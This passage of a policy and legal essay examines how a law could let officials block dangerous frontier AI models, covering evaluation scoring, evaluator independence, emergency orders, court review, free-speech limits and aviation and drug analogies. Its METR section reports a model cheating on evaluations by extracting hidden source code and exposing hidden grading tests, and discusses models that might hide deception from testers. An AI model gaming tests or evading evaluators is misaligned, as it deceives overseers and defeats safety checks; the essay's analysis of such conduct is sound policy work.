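METR measures a model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs. For example, a model with a 10-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a person 10 hours.

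GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts. The table compares the results with the limit in a hypothetical law that blocks any model with a time horizon above 30 hours.

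| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range | Under a 30-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Allowed |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Blocked |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range | Blocked |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Even its standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gives a range that includes the 30-hour limit.

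Congress could settle the scoring in advance by adopting METR's standard method. The law would then treat everyone the same, but a model that broke into its test environment would score lower than one that did the work honestly and so would be more likely to pass, which is nearly the opposite of what a law concerned with hacking should do.

METR still judged, based on other scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI progress, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but it was an expert judgement that relied partly on the developer's own figures. A law that depended on such a judgement would be applying a standard rather than a rule, even if the statute contained a number.

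A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment, though this does not prove that it changed its behaviour to look safe. METR's concern was about later models. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for testers to see, but a future model that misbehaved much less might have become safer or might have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary pre-release tests cannot show which explanation is right, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

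A rule that blocked any model caught deceiving its testers could therefore miss the models that deceive skilfully and stop only the clumsy ones. It could also give developers a reason to train away the visible signs of deception. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training can teach a model to hide its intentions.

The result also depends on which safeguards are switched on. Under the "as deployed" test in Anthropic's framework, Fable 5 might pass and Mythos 5 fail, though they are versions of the same model. Testing without safeguards better shows what would happen if someone stole the weights or found a jailbreak, and much of the June dispute was about which of these questions mattered. OpenAI gave METR both the finished GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without guardrails, but METR's post doesn't compare them, so it doesn't show how much the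 safeguards affected the results.

A law should probably require testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The result with safeguards deserves considerable weight for a hosted model, because the developer can repair them, but much less for an open-weight model, because users can remove them.

A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. Scale AI's chemistry test, DualChem, has 600 questions about work with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Congress could easily forbid the release of any model that scores above 65%, but the danger it would want to prevent is a model helping a novice make a weapon, and accuracy on chemistry questions doesn't show how much closer the novice would get.

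### What a good but imperfect test would do

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if few models are dangerous. In a hypothetical example, officials screen 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, with a test that correctly classifies 90% of each kind. The test catches 45 of the dangerous models and misses five, but it also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. If officials blocked every flagged model, they would block 140, and about two-thirds of those would be safe.

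If officials set a stricter bar for blocking, the test might catch only 70% of the dangerous models but wrongly flag just 1% of the safe ones. Officials would then block 35 dangerous models and about 10 safe ones, and miss 15 dangerous ones. Nearly four out of five blocks would now be correct, but three times as many dangerous models would get through.

Moving to the stricter bar spares about 85 safe models and releases 10 more dangerous ones. The looser test is therefore better if

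harm from releasing one dangerous model > about 8.5 × cost of blocking one safe model

If "dangerous" means a serious chance of a pandemic, almost any legislator would accept 85 unnecessary blocks to stop 10 such models. If it means some extra help for ordinary criminals, and each block shuts down a product that millions of people use, the stricter bar for blocking looks better. Test results can't determine which bar is right. Congress could choose one in the statute or leave the choice to whoever sets the passing score.

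The false alarms could also lead to favouritism. Under the looser test, 95 developers would have safe models blocked. If an official could waive the block, each developer would have a reason to offer him something. They would have much less to bargain over if a flagged model instead got a careful second test within a few days.

The compute filter that Weil and colleagues suggest would also reduce false alarms. If it first removed 800 models, all of them safe, the same 90% test would flag 45 dangerous models and only 15 safe ones.

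An agency might see 20 frontier models a year. If 5% of them were dangerous, the agency would see one a year. At that rate, it could take many years to find out whether a test catches 90% of dangerous models or only 60%, and by then developers would be releasing different models.

### Does the discretion just move to the evaluator?

Anthropic's "cabined discretion" option would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. One objection is that this would shift the discretion to the evaluator, and METR's figures show how much a single scoring choice can change the result.

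Khan finds discretion at an even earlier stage, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would write the methods for measuring how far AI is speeding up its own development, but it would write them with the developers and rely on measurements they supplied. The developers could then influence what the law meant without any change to the statute.

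The objection is correct that somebody must use judgement, but this option divides the power between the evaluator and the agency. The agency can take a model offline only if an evaluator has found it dangerous, and the evaluator can't take it offline itself. An evaluator can also publish its method before it sees the model, and other specialists can later repeat the test, which they couldn't do with the Commerce Secretary's opinion in June.

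Lenient evaluators are a bigger problem. If the agency can't act without an evaluator's finding, a developer that finds one lenient evaluator is largely safe from a block, however worried the agency's own experts are. This requirement therefore makes extortion harder, but it also matters much more who chooses the evaluator.

### Evaluator shopping and its remedies

Anthropic's framework calls it "evaluator shopping" when a company seeks out whichever evaluator will ask the least of it. Companies can currently do this freely. They hire even the auditors that the White House accord requires, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

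OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire shows why an evaluator's commercial ties matter. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a law shouldn't let a developer avoid a block because of a reassuring report from a company it might buy. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would rule out evaluators that have other significant business with the company they assess.

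Anthropic suggests several remedies, among them licensing, random assignment and pooled funding, but offers no evidence of how well they would work for AI.

Licensing would keep out evaluators that lack skill or have obvious conflicts of interest. But the licensing body would have discretion of its own, and could threaten the licence of an evaluator that had criticised a favoured company. Khan also points out that hardly anyone is qualified to audit frontier AI yet, so a demanding licence might leave almost nobody to do the work.

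Assigning evaluators at random would keep developers from shopping for friendly ones and officials from picking hostile ones. In Anthropic's version, agencies would rate evaluators on criteria fixed in advance and could randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers. But this requires several evaluators with similar skills. If only two groups can assess a biological risk properly, a developer can guess which will be assigned and has a reason to stay on good terms with both.

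Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, so an evaluator wouldn't lose its income by finding against one of them. But if the companies ran the fund together, an evaluator that annoyed all of them could still lose its income. The law would also need to guarantee evaluators access, because an evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill for access might hold back even if its funding is independent.

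Published reasons would help guard against both leniency and political pressure. Because METR published all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, readers could see how much the estimates depended on the scoring. But OpenAI had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI didn't use its review to change any conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

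Apollo's terms are somewhat better. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the removals affect its conclusions. However, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal, but readers may never learn what the employee said. A statute could give that decision to someone other than the developer.

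A second opinion can work better than a stricter bar. In the example of 1,000 models, suppose officials block a model only if two independent tests, each right 90% of the time, both flag it. They would catch 81% of the dangerous models, or about 40, and wrongly block 1% of the safe ones, or about 10. The stricter bar caught 35 for the same number of false alarms.

The calculation assumes the two tests' errors are unrelated. If a model recognises both tests and behaves well in each, the second test adds no information. The evaluators should therefore use different methods. For instance, one could test the finished model while the other examines its training records and what it did inside the company.

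Khan suggests that the government could do the evaluations itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Evaluators would then no longer be paid by the company they assess, but the White House could pressure them over their findings, as it has already pressured CAISI. Pairing CAISI with a randomly assigned private evaluator would be safer than relying on either alone, because the developer and the president would rarely push both evaluators toward the same finding.

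The law would also have to settle what happens when the two disagree. A hosted model could stay available while a third team examined the evidence, since officials could still withdraw it. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights should have to wait for the third team's conclusion.

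## Emergency orders, deadlines and court review

Even two careful evaluators will sometimes be wrong about a model, and officials can misuse a correct finding. Procedural rules limit the damage by specifying what officials must do before and after they block a model. These rules are especially useful when Congress broadly defines when officials can block a model, because a deadline or a right of appeal works the same way for a danger nobody foresaw. But following them takes time, and a model may cause harm in the meantime.

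### Six limits on a broad power

If officials must give written reasons on the day of the order, they can't find a justification later. The Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic defended three measures but was written after two of them. US courts normally judge an agency's action by the reasons it gave at the time, and they can reject a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to accept the Commerce Secretary's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed "contrived".

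Writing a full statement may delay an urgent order, so a law could accept one page on the first day and the full statement a week later. Any details that would help attackers could go in a confidential annex. Maldonado also proposes that Congress create a standard system for rating jailbreaks, so that "severe risk" has a consistent technical meaning. An official who exaggerated a flaw would then have to give it a rating that specialists could dispute.

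Advance notice gives the developer a chance to respond before it loses its customers. This prevents honest mistakes as well as abuse, since the developer may know, for example, that a jailbreak no longer works. But a developer that learns a block is coming could rush to publish the model's weights. Officials therefore need to be able to skip notice in an emergency, but they should have to explain why, or they may start calling every case an emergency.

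If a provisional order lapses unless a court confirms it within, say, 14 days, officials can't keep a model offline by doing nothing. They have to take their evidence to a judge even when the developer would rather make a deal than sue. But a dangerous model could come back online because government lawyers missed the deadline or the judge needed longer to understand the evidence. One short extension, which only the judge could grant, would reduce that risk. The law would also have to stop officials from replacing a lapsed order with an identical one.

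Under a review deadline like the one in the American AI Security Act, a developer can release its model if officials don't decide in time. Officials therefore gain nothing by delaying, but if an agency can examine two models a month and receives five with a 30-day deadline, three will be released without a proper examination. Congress could let the agency pause the deadline while a developer withholds information, but officials who wanted more time, or a favour, could then keep asking questions. The release of an open-weight model can't be undone, so for these models it may be better to let the agency ask a court for more time and make the developer wait for the court's answer.

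Expedited appeal matters because ordinary lawsuits are slower than private deals. Even Judge Lin's quick injunction against the Pentagon took 17 days, and she put it on hold for seven more to let the government appeal, Bloomberg Government reported. On that timetable, a lawsuit filed on the day of the June export order would have brought Fable 5 back on 6 July at the earliest, six days after Commerce lifted the order. Congress could require a first ruling within a week, and aviation law already sets deadlines for emergency appeals. But a hurried judge is more likely to make a mistake, either by putting a dangerous model back on sale or by simply trusting the government.

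Finally, a duty to treat equivalent models alike prevents officials from singling out a company they dislike. But comparing every rival model before acting could take weeks, and officials might hesitate to stop one dangerous model if they then had to stop several others. The law could let them act against the first model immediately and give them 14 days to restrict equivalent models or publish their reasons for not doing so.

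### One emergency from order to judgment

Suppose a city's water company finds on a Monday that intruders have used a hosted model to take over its pumps. Engineers at the responsible agency reproduce the attack that afternoon. The agency orders the developer to stop the model from working on industrial control software, gives a page of reasons, and does not restrict the model's other uses. The developer must also keep the model's weights and operating records. The AI Kill Switch Act would require this, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Without the weights and records, a judge could not later check what the model had been able to do.

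On Wednesday the developer replies that the attack works only on one obsolete pump controller and that a rival's model can do the same thing. The agency tests the rival's model, confirms that it can, and restricts it too.

The following Monday the agency asks a court to confirm both orders. The judge hears the sensitive evidence in a closed session, with help from a technical expert. On day 12 she finds that the danger is real but that the orders are too broad, because they also stop engineers from using the models to repair power stations. She narrows the orders to cover only pump controllers.

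By day 20 the first developer has built a better filter. An outside evaluator tries the attack 500 times and fails every time, which suggests the attack works less than about 0.6% of the time, if the attempts were a fair sample. The agency has three days to lift the order or explain why the repair isn't good enough, and it lifts the order.

The court still has to decide whether the original order was lawful, but US courts generally dismiss a case once the dispute is over. They make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and always end too soon for review. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, faced this difficulty after Commerce withdrew the order. Congress could keep such cases going by letting developers claim compensation for an unlawful block. That would make officials more careful, but perhaps also reluctant to block models when they should.

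### Acting first or suing first

The Institute for Law & AI describes both approaches in existing law. BIS can act first, by letter, as it did against Nvidia in August 2022. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has to bring a case against each company, though it can do so over harm that is only likely. It can still get strong remedies, and in several cases it got companies to delete AI models built with illegally collected data.

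Most of those cases ended in settlements, so officials and developers still bargain when officials sue first. But the developer's product stays on sale in the meantime, which gives officials less leverage.

A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. In federal court, an order granted without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it. Requiring officials to sue before blocking a model therefore need not delay them for months, but they must gather enough evidence to persuade a judge.

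Whether acting first is worth it depends on how long each court step takes. Officials should act first if

chance they are right × daily harm × days to get a court order > chance they are wrong × daily cost of a block × days until a court reviews it

Fast court review makes it easier to justify letting officials block a model before a court approves the order. As an invented example, suppose a court would need two days to grant an order, or ten days to review one that officials had already imposed, and a block costs $20 million a day. If officials are right half the time, acting first makes sense when a dangerous model would do more than $100 million of harm a day. If they are right only one time in five, the threshold rises to $400 million. Cutting the review from ten days to five would halve both thresholds.

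The calculation holds only if harm stops when the block begins, so it doesn't fit the publication of weights, where two days' delay can make the block useless. Officials should probably have to sue first in ordinary cases but be allowed to act first when harm is close or the release is irreversible, with a court hearing soon afterwards.

### What export law leaves for a court to review

The June order was issued under the Export Control Reform Act, which removes most ordinary review. The Act exempts the government's functions under it from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821), which normally requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions.

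There are two exceptions. The first covers civil penalties, which Commerce can impose only after notice and the opportunity for a formal hearing, according to the U.S. Code. The second covers penalties under the anti-boycott rules, which bar American companies from joining certain foreign boycotts. Neither helps a developer that has just received a letter requiring a licence. The developer could get a hearing by disobeying the letter and waiting for Commerce to seek a fine, but the fine for each violation can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The developer would also risk criminal prosecution.

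A repealed export statute let a company appeal a sanction to the federal appeals court in Washington within 15 days, and the court could suspend the sanction during the appeal (U.S. Code). The appeal covered only sanctions, so a company could not have used it to challenge a decision to require a licence.

Two kinds of challenge remain. Courts will generally still hear a claim that an official violated the Constitution, and they may hear a claim that an official acted entirely outside the powers Congress granted. The second is very hard to win, and in 2025 the Supreme Court called it "essentially a Hail Mary pass". In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the export law didn't allow the Commerce Department to put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against the company, saying it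 had to show that the department had clearly violated a specific command in the statute.

The doubts about the June order look weaker under that test. A lawyer could make a good case that typing a question into Fable 5 isn't an export, but even if Commerce was wrong about that, it could still win as long as its reading was not plainly forbidden.

Judges defer to the government on national security even where ordinary review is available. They defer most on predictions, such as whether a foreign army might misuse a technology, because they lack the expertise and often the intelligence reports to assess them. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted the government's view that even peaceful training for terrorist groups could help them commit violence. Lin quoted another part of that opinion against the Pentagon, that national security concerns "do not warrant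 abdication of the judicial role", according to Jones Walker, a law firm.

A new AI statute could restore ordinary review by stating that the Administrative Procedure Act applies. Judges would still defer to the official on how dangerous a model was, but they could require the official to look at evidence and give a reason that fits it.

### Is blocking a model a restraint on speech?

The First Amendment forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that block speech before it happens. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from free-speech advocates at The Eternally Radical Idea, described the June export controls as a prior restraint or a licensing system. That would be right only if a model, its weights or its answers count as speech, which no Supreme Court decision settles.

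The closest precedent also concerned export controls. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required a licence. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999, holding that his source code was protected expression because programmers use such code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place, so the decision is not binding. Other appeals courts have agreed that code can be expressive, but they also consider what it does when a computer runs it.

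Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this distinction to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect weights, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to communicate with another person. Their paper came out of a mentoring project, and its publisher calls it a starting point rather than the final word in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, also regards weights mainly as instructions to a machine. By contrast, an essay in Lawfare argues that language models are made from human expression to produce more of it, and so have a claim to be "pure speech".

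The law professor Peter Salib argues that a model's answers are nobody's protected speech, because neither the developer nor the user has thought of or endorsed what the model will write. He still expects courts to apply some weaker protection, as they do when a government regulates loudspeakers. Mark and Scher would protect text that people use a model to create, and Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, warns that without protection the government would decide what AI may tell people.

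Recent rulings give only limited guidance on blocking a model's release. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that a court refused to block A.B. 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, because the law probably regulated only commercial speech. But a duty to publish information is much milder than a ban on release. The Supreme Court decided a closer case in January 2025, when it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. It assumed that the First Amendment applied but used a fairly lenient test, because the law was aimed at foreign control of Americans' data and not at any opinion. A block based on a model's hacking ability might get similar treatment, but one based on its political answers should not.

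If courts do treat release as speech, the procedure for blocking it becomes a constitutional requirement. Ronald Freedman, a cinema owner, showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to Maryland's censors, who would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction and set out what a system of film licensing needs:

- The censor must prove that the film is unprotected.
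- Any restraint before a court rules must be brief and have a fixed limit.
- Within that time, the censor must either approve the film or go to court.
- The court must decide promptly.

A provisional order that lapses unless a judge confirms it would meet most of these requirements. The June order met none of them, since it had no end date, the government didn't have to go to court, and Anthropic would have had to prove its case under a law that restricts review. In its 1999 decision for Bernstein, the court criticised the export rules of that time on similar grounds, and for giving officials too much discretion.

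Courts don't always require all of these safeguards. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large park events without these safeguards, because the city's rules had nothing to do with what people said at the events. It still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let courts check their decisions. An AI law based only on models' dangerous abilities might be treated the same way. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. That seems wise, since the government could lose its blocking power in the middle of an emergency if a court struck the law down.

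Procedure alone would not justify every restraint. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a well-designed approval system for models, but to demand a direct, immediate and irreparable threat before letting the government stop researchers from publishing their findings. In 1979 a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Similar material appeared elsewhere six months later and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

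### Due process, retaliation and unequal treatment

The Constitution also bars the government from taking property without due process, which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. Officials can act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. The Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize rotten poultry on that basis in 1908, and in 1981 it upheld immediate orders to close dangerous mines.

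It is less clear what property the government would be taking from a developer. A company with a model on sale has contracts and paying customers, and a court would probably treat losing them as serious. A company still waiting for approval may not yet have anything the government could take. Under existing law, a person has a right to a licence only if the statute says officials must grant it to anyone who meets the conditions. If officials "may" grant it when they think fit, the applicant usually has no such right. Broad discretion therefore also weakens a developer's claim to a fair hearing. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk to an approval system negligible, but they advise lawmakers to state what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

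A retaliation claim can succeed even if officials had the power to act. The company has to show that it said something the First Amendment protects and that officials punished it for saying it. The government then has to show that it would have done the same anyway. Anthropic won on this ground in California, where Lin's *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) found that the government had not rebutted the company's initial case. Anthropic had argued with the Pentagon in public, but a developer that officials punish for refusing a private favour, or for competing with their friends, may have no protected speech to support a claim.

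Such a developer could claim selective enforcement instead, but courts presume that officials act properly and are reluctant to let companies search government files for evidence to the contrary. In 2008 the Supreme Court gave the example of a police officer who tickets only one of many speeding drivers. That driver has no constitutional claim just because the officer can't explain the choice, since the job involves that kind of discretion. Mark and Scher likewise expect few equal protection problems for limits on model release. So a developer that wants the same treatment as its rivals needs a statute that requires it.

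### How much Congress can leave to officials

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand its lawmaking power to the executive. The test is easy to pass, because a statute only needs an "intelligible principle" to guide officials. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only in 1935, and in 2025 it declined to adopt a stricter test. It has upheld instructions as general as setting air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the earlier export statute, even though that law blocked most court review.

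A power to block models that pose an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties would therefore almost certainly survive a court challenge. A power to block any model "whenever the Secretary thinks fit" would be easier to challenge, though no court has ruled on an AI law of either kind. Several justices would like a stricter doctrine, which gives drafters another reason to specify which harms justify blocking a model.

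The related major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle for an administration that acts without Congress. Under it, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that an approval system for AI needs new legislation. An official who tried to license every frontier model under export law would have to overcome this objection, which is weaker against a short order aimed at two models.

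### Secret evidence and slow courts

A sceptic may still doubt that deadlines and court review would help. The government can say that its evidence is classified, the judge can defer to the government, and the developer can run short of money before the court rules.

Courts have partly addressed the problem of secret evidence. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, even though no court could review the president's final decision. In the TikTok case the government submitted classified evidence, but the Supreme Court said it had based its decision on the public record alone. Congress could go further by letting lawyers with security clearances read the secret evidence on the developer's behalf, as lawyers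 for Guantanamo detainees have done.

However, cleared lawyers can't tell their client everything, and only the developer's own engineers may be able to see that a test was faulty. Secret claims about what a model can do are still easier to check than most intelligence, because a cleared evaluator can run the model and try to repeat the result, so the judge doesn't have to rely entirely on a secret report. That wouldn't work for a secret about people, such as a foreign spy having gained access to the model.

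Courts can also move quickly when a deadline forces them to. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case a week after hearing it and two days before the law took effect, although the lower court had taken about seven months. In *Freedman* the justices pointed to a possible model, a New York procedure for obscene books that gave the seller a hearing within a day of his reply and required a decision within two days of its end. A frontier model is harder to judge than a book, so a court would need technical advisers ready in advance.

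Officials might also disobey a court ruling they thought dangerous. *The Once and Future Fable 5* (2026), a commentary on the June order, predicts that governments will work around, override or ignore rulings about AI that they find sufficiently unacceptable. This risk is a reason to make provisional orders expire automatically. When an order against a hosted model expires, the developer can switch the model back on without waiting for officials to act, and officials who still want it offline must find a lawful ground or openly break the law.

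## Existing powers over aircraft, medicines and AI in the EU and China

Officials have stopped dangerous products for decades under laws that give them varying amounts of discretion. In the United States, they can ground an aircraft or suspend a medicine. China has screened public chatbots since 2023, and the European Commission has been able to request the recall of an AI model since August 2026. The aviation record matters most to the current debate because Amodei wants Congress to copy how aviation is regulated.

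### How the FAA approves an airliner and grounds one

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner, through a process called type certification, before airlines can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which safety regulations apply and how to show that the design meets each one. Analysis, ground tests and test flights follow. Many requirements are strict rules. For example, a full load of passengers must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked, and the wings must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. If the design passes, by statute the FAA "shall" issue the certificate, so an official who wanted a favour in return for it would have to stall or misreport a test.

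When a manufacturer proposes an aircraft design that existing regulations don't cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it and normally publishes them for comment. Officials use discretion in writing the requirement, but the manufacturer knows what it has to meet before they judge the design. An AI agency could do the same for a model with an unfamiliar ability, if it could write a good test quickly enough.

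The FAA's emergency power is much looser. If the agency's head finds that a safety emergency requires immediate action, he or she can issue an order that takes effect at once. The statute doesn't list the possible emergencies, and no outside body has to confirm the finding. Anyone with a substantial interest in such an order has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, according to *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA order that grounded the 737 MAX.

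Appeals are faster when the FAA cites an emergency to suspend or revoke a certificate, such as an airline's. The holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. On that timetable, Anthropic would have had the first answer about the June export order by 19 June, eleven days before Commerce lifted the order.

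### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. Investigators found that in both crashes, flight-control software had relied on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

| March 2019 | Other countries | United States |
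|---|---|---|
| 11 | China and Indonesia ground the MAX | The FAA says the aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 | The EU, Britain, Australia and others follow | The FAA sees no basis for a grounding |
| 13 | Canada follows | Boeing recommends a worldwide suspension, and the FAA grounds the MAX |

The EU's aviation regulator and at least 42 countries grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. The FAA had maintained that it had no data to show the jets were unsafe. Canada acted on satellite tracking that showed possible but unproven similarities between the two crashes, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. When the FAA grounded the jets, it also cited refined satellite data, along with wreckage that showed how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured just after take-off.

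The order was well drafted. It gave the evidence in a paragraph, and it covered the MAX 9, which had not crashed, because its design features are nearly identical to those of the MAX 8. It also let airlines fly empty aircraft to storage or for repairs and tests.

The process was still open to political pressure. President Trump announced the order himself at about 2:30 p.m., according to AIN (2019), and Boeing's chief executive had reportedly called him the day before to vouch for the plane. There is no public proof that the call delayed anything.

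The FAA could lawfully have grounded the MAX on 10 March, but its discretion also allowed it to wait. Other regulators acted sooner, on weaker evidence. The FAA chose to wait for evidence of a physical link between the crashes, which is a defensible policy because aircraft crash for many unrelated reasons.

But the numbers alone were already worrying. Earlier 737s had roughly one fatal crash in five million flights, and the MAX had made about half a million. An equally safe aircraft would have had 0.1 fatal crashes on average over that many flights, and the chance of two or more would be

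1 − (1 + 0.1) × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. A rule that grounded any new type after two unexplained fatal crashes within a year would have stopped the MAX immediately. Somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand, though, and it would have done nothing after the first crash.

The more harmful delay came in the 132 days between the crashes. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive (listed in its *737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary v 1*, 2021) that told airlines how pilots should respond if the fault recurred. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A House committee made this estimate public a year later. The FAA could choose a milder remedy than grounding without publishing its reasons, so airlines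 and foreign regulators had no chance to question the choice.

The MAX stayed grounded for 20 months because the order had no expiry date. The FAA and others identified seven safety issues, and Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight control computers at once, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The FAA (2020) said it was following "a thorough process, not a prescribed timeline". That was probably right for an aircraft that airlines will fly for 25 years, but a 20-month block on an AI model would last through most of the model's commercial life.

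### Is a frontier model like an airliner?

Amodei considers cars, airplanes and drugs the best comparison for today's AI, because all three are essential to the economy and can kill many people if badly designed. He wants frontier models to be tested and audited as airplanes are.

Aircraft engineers know the main ways an airliner fails and have agreed on tests for them. A wing that breaks at 1.4 times its expected load fails, whoever runs the test. Frontier models have no equivalent, and evaluators can't yet agree even on how to score a model that cheats.

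Amodei concedes some of this in a footnote. He says that when Anthropic wrote fixed lists of requirements for its own future models, it was very likely that unimportant items would take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks were left off the list. Even for a listed risk such as hacking, someone has to decide what test score should keep a model off the market. Congress would need that number to write a rule like the one for wings.

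Airliners also build up long service records. One type may make millions of flights over several decades, which is why two crashes in half a million flights revealed so much. AI developers replace their models within months, and a criminal who gets help from one may leave no trace of it. Past safety is also weaker evidence for a model than for an aircraft, because attackers keep looking for new ways around the model's safeguards.

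Certification depends on honest manufacturers. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes. The knowledge gap between developer and regulator is even wider in AI, so strict approval criteria would need to be paired with a strong duty of disclosure.

These differences weaken the case for approval by checklist more than the case for emergency powers. The FAA can act on its own judgement in an emergency, but Anthropic's "cabined discretion" option would make an AI agency wait for a finding by the developer or an evaluator. If models are harder to test than aircraft, the comparison supports a broader emergency power than the one Anthropic describes.

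In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026), an analyst repeated the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules to protect its lead. There may be a parallel in aviation, where Boeing and Airbus build nearly all large airliners. Certification is expensive, but the cost of developing an airliner would keep most newcomers out anyway.

### Medicines and the "imminent hazard" power

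The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine unless it finds one of the grounds for refusal in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. These include inadequate safety tests, unreliable manufacturing, misleading labels and a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Congress defined that evidence as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. If the FDA refuses a drug, the company is entitled to a hearing.

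"Safe" is still a standard, because a cancer drug may be worth taking despite side effects that nobody would accept from a headache pill. But the FDA has judged thousands of drugs, so a company can usually find a similar one and see what the agency demanded.

Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the approval process, and he fears that the FDA will hold back medicines discovered with AI. In the same essay, he cites drug regulation as a model for regulating AI and asks for faster drug approvals. The two positions are compatible, but a seven-year review of an AI model would amount to a ban.

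The FDA normally has to offer a hearing before it withdraws an approved drug. But the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately if they find an "imminent hazard to the public health", with an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary can't delegate this decision.

Congress created that power in 1962, and only one Secretary seems to have used it. In 1977 Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, and gave doctors up to 90 days to move patients to other treatments. This is some evidence that a clear statutory power would not make blocking routine. However, manufacturers usually withdraw a dangerous drug when the FDA presses them to, so the power also works as a threat, and that use leaves little record.

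### The Plan B cases

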